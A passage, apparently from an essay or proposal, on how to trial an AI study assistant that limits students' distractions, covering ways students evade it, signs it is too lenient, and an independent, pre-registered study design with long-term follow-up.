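- claim emergencies that didn't happen;
- switch it off, or watch on their phones instead;
- finish their chapters but rest less and see less of their families.

An assistant may be too lenient if users rate its replies highly at night and poorly at noon, or if their late nights become more frequent. Researchers would have to ask a student whether she is watching videos on her phone. This is particularly easy to miss, because she would appear in the assistant's records to have stopped watching.

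Researchers from outside the company should run the trial, choose the main outcomes before it starts, and publish the results even if the ordinary blocker does best. They should keep following students who stop using the assistant, so that the results don't come only from students it suited.

The developer would have to use the six-week results to decide whether to release the assistant, while continuing to follow the students in case later results reveal a fault that newer versions share.
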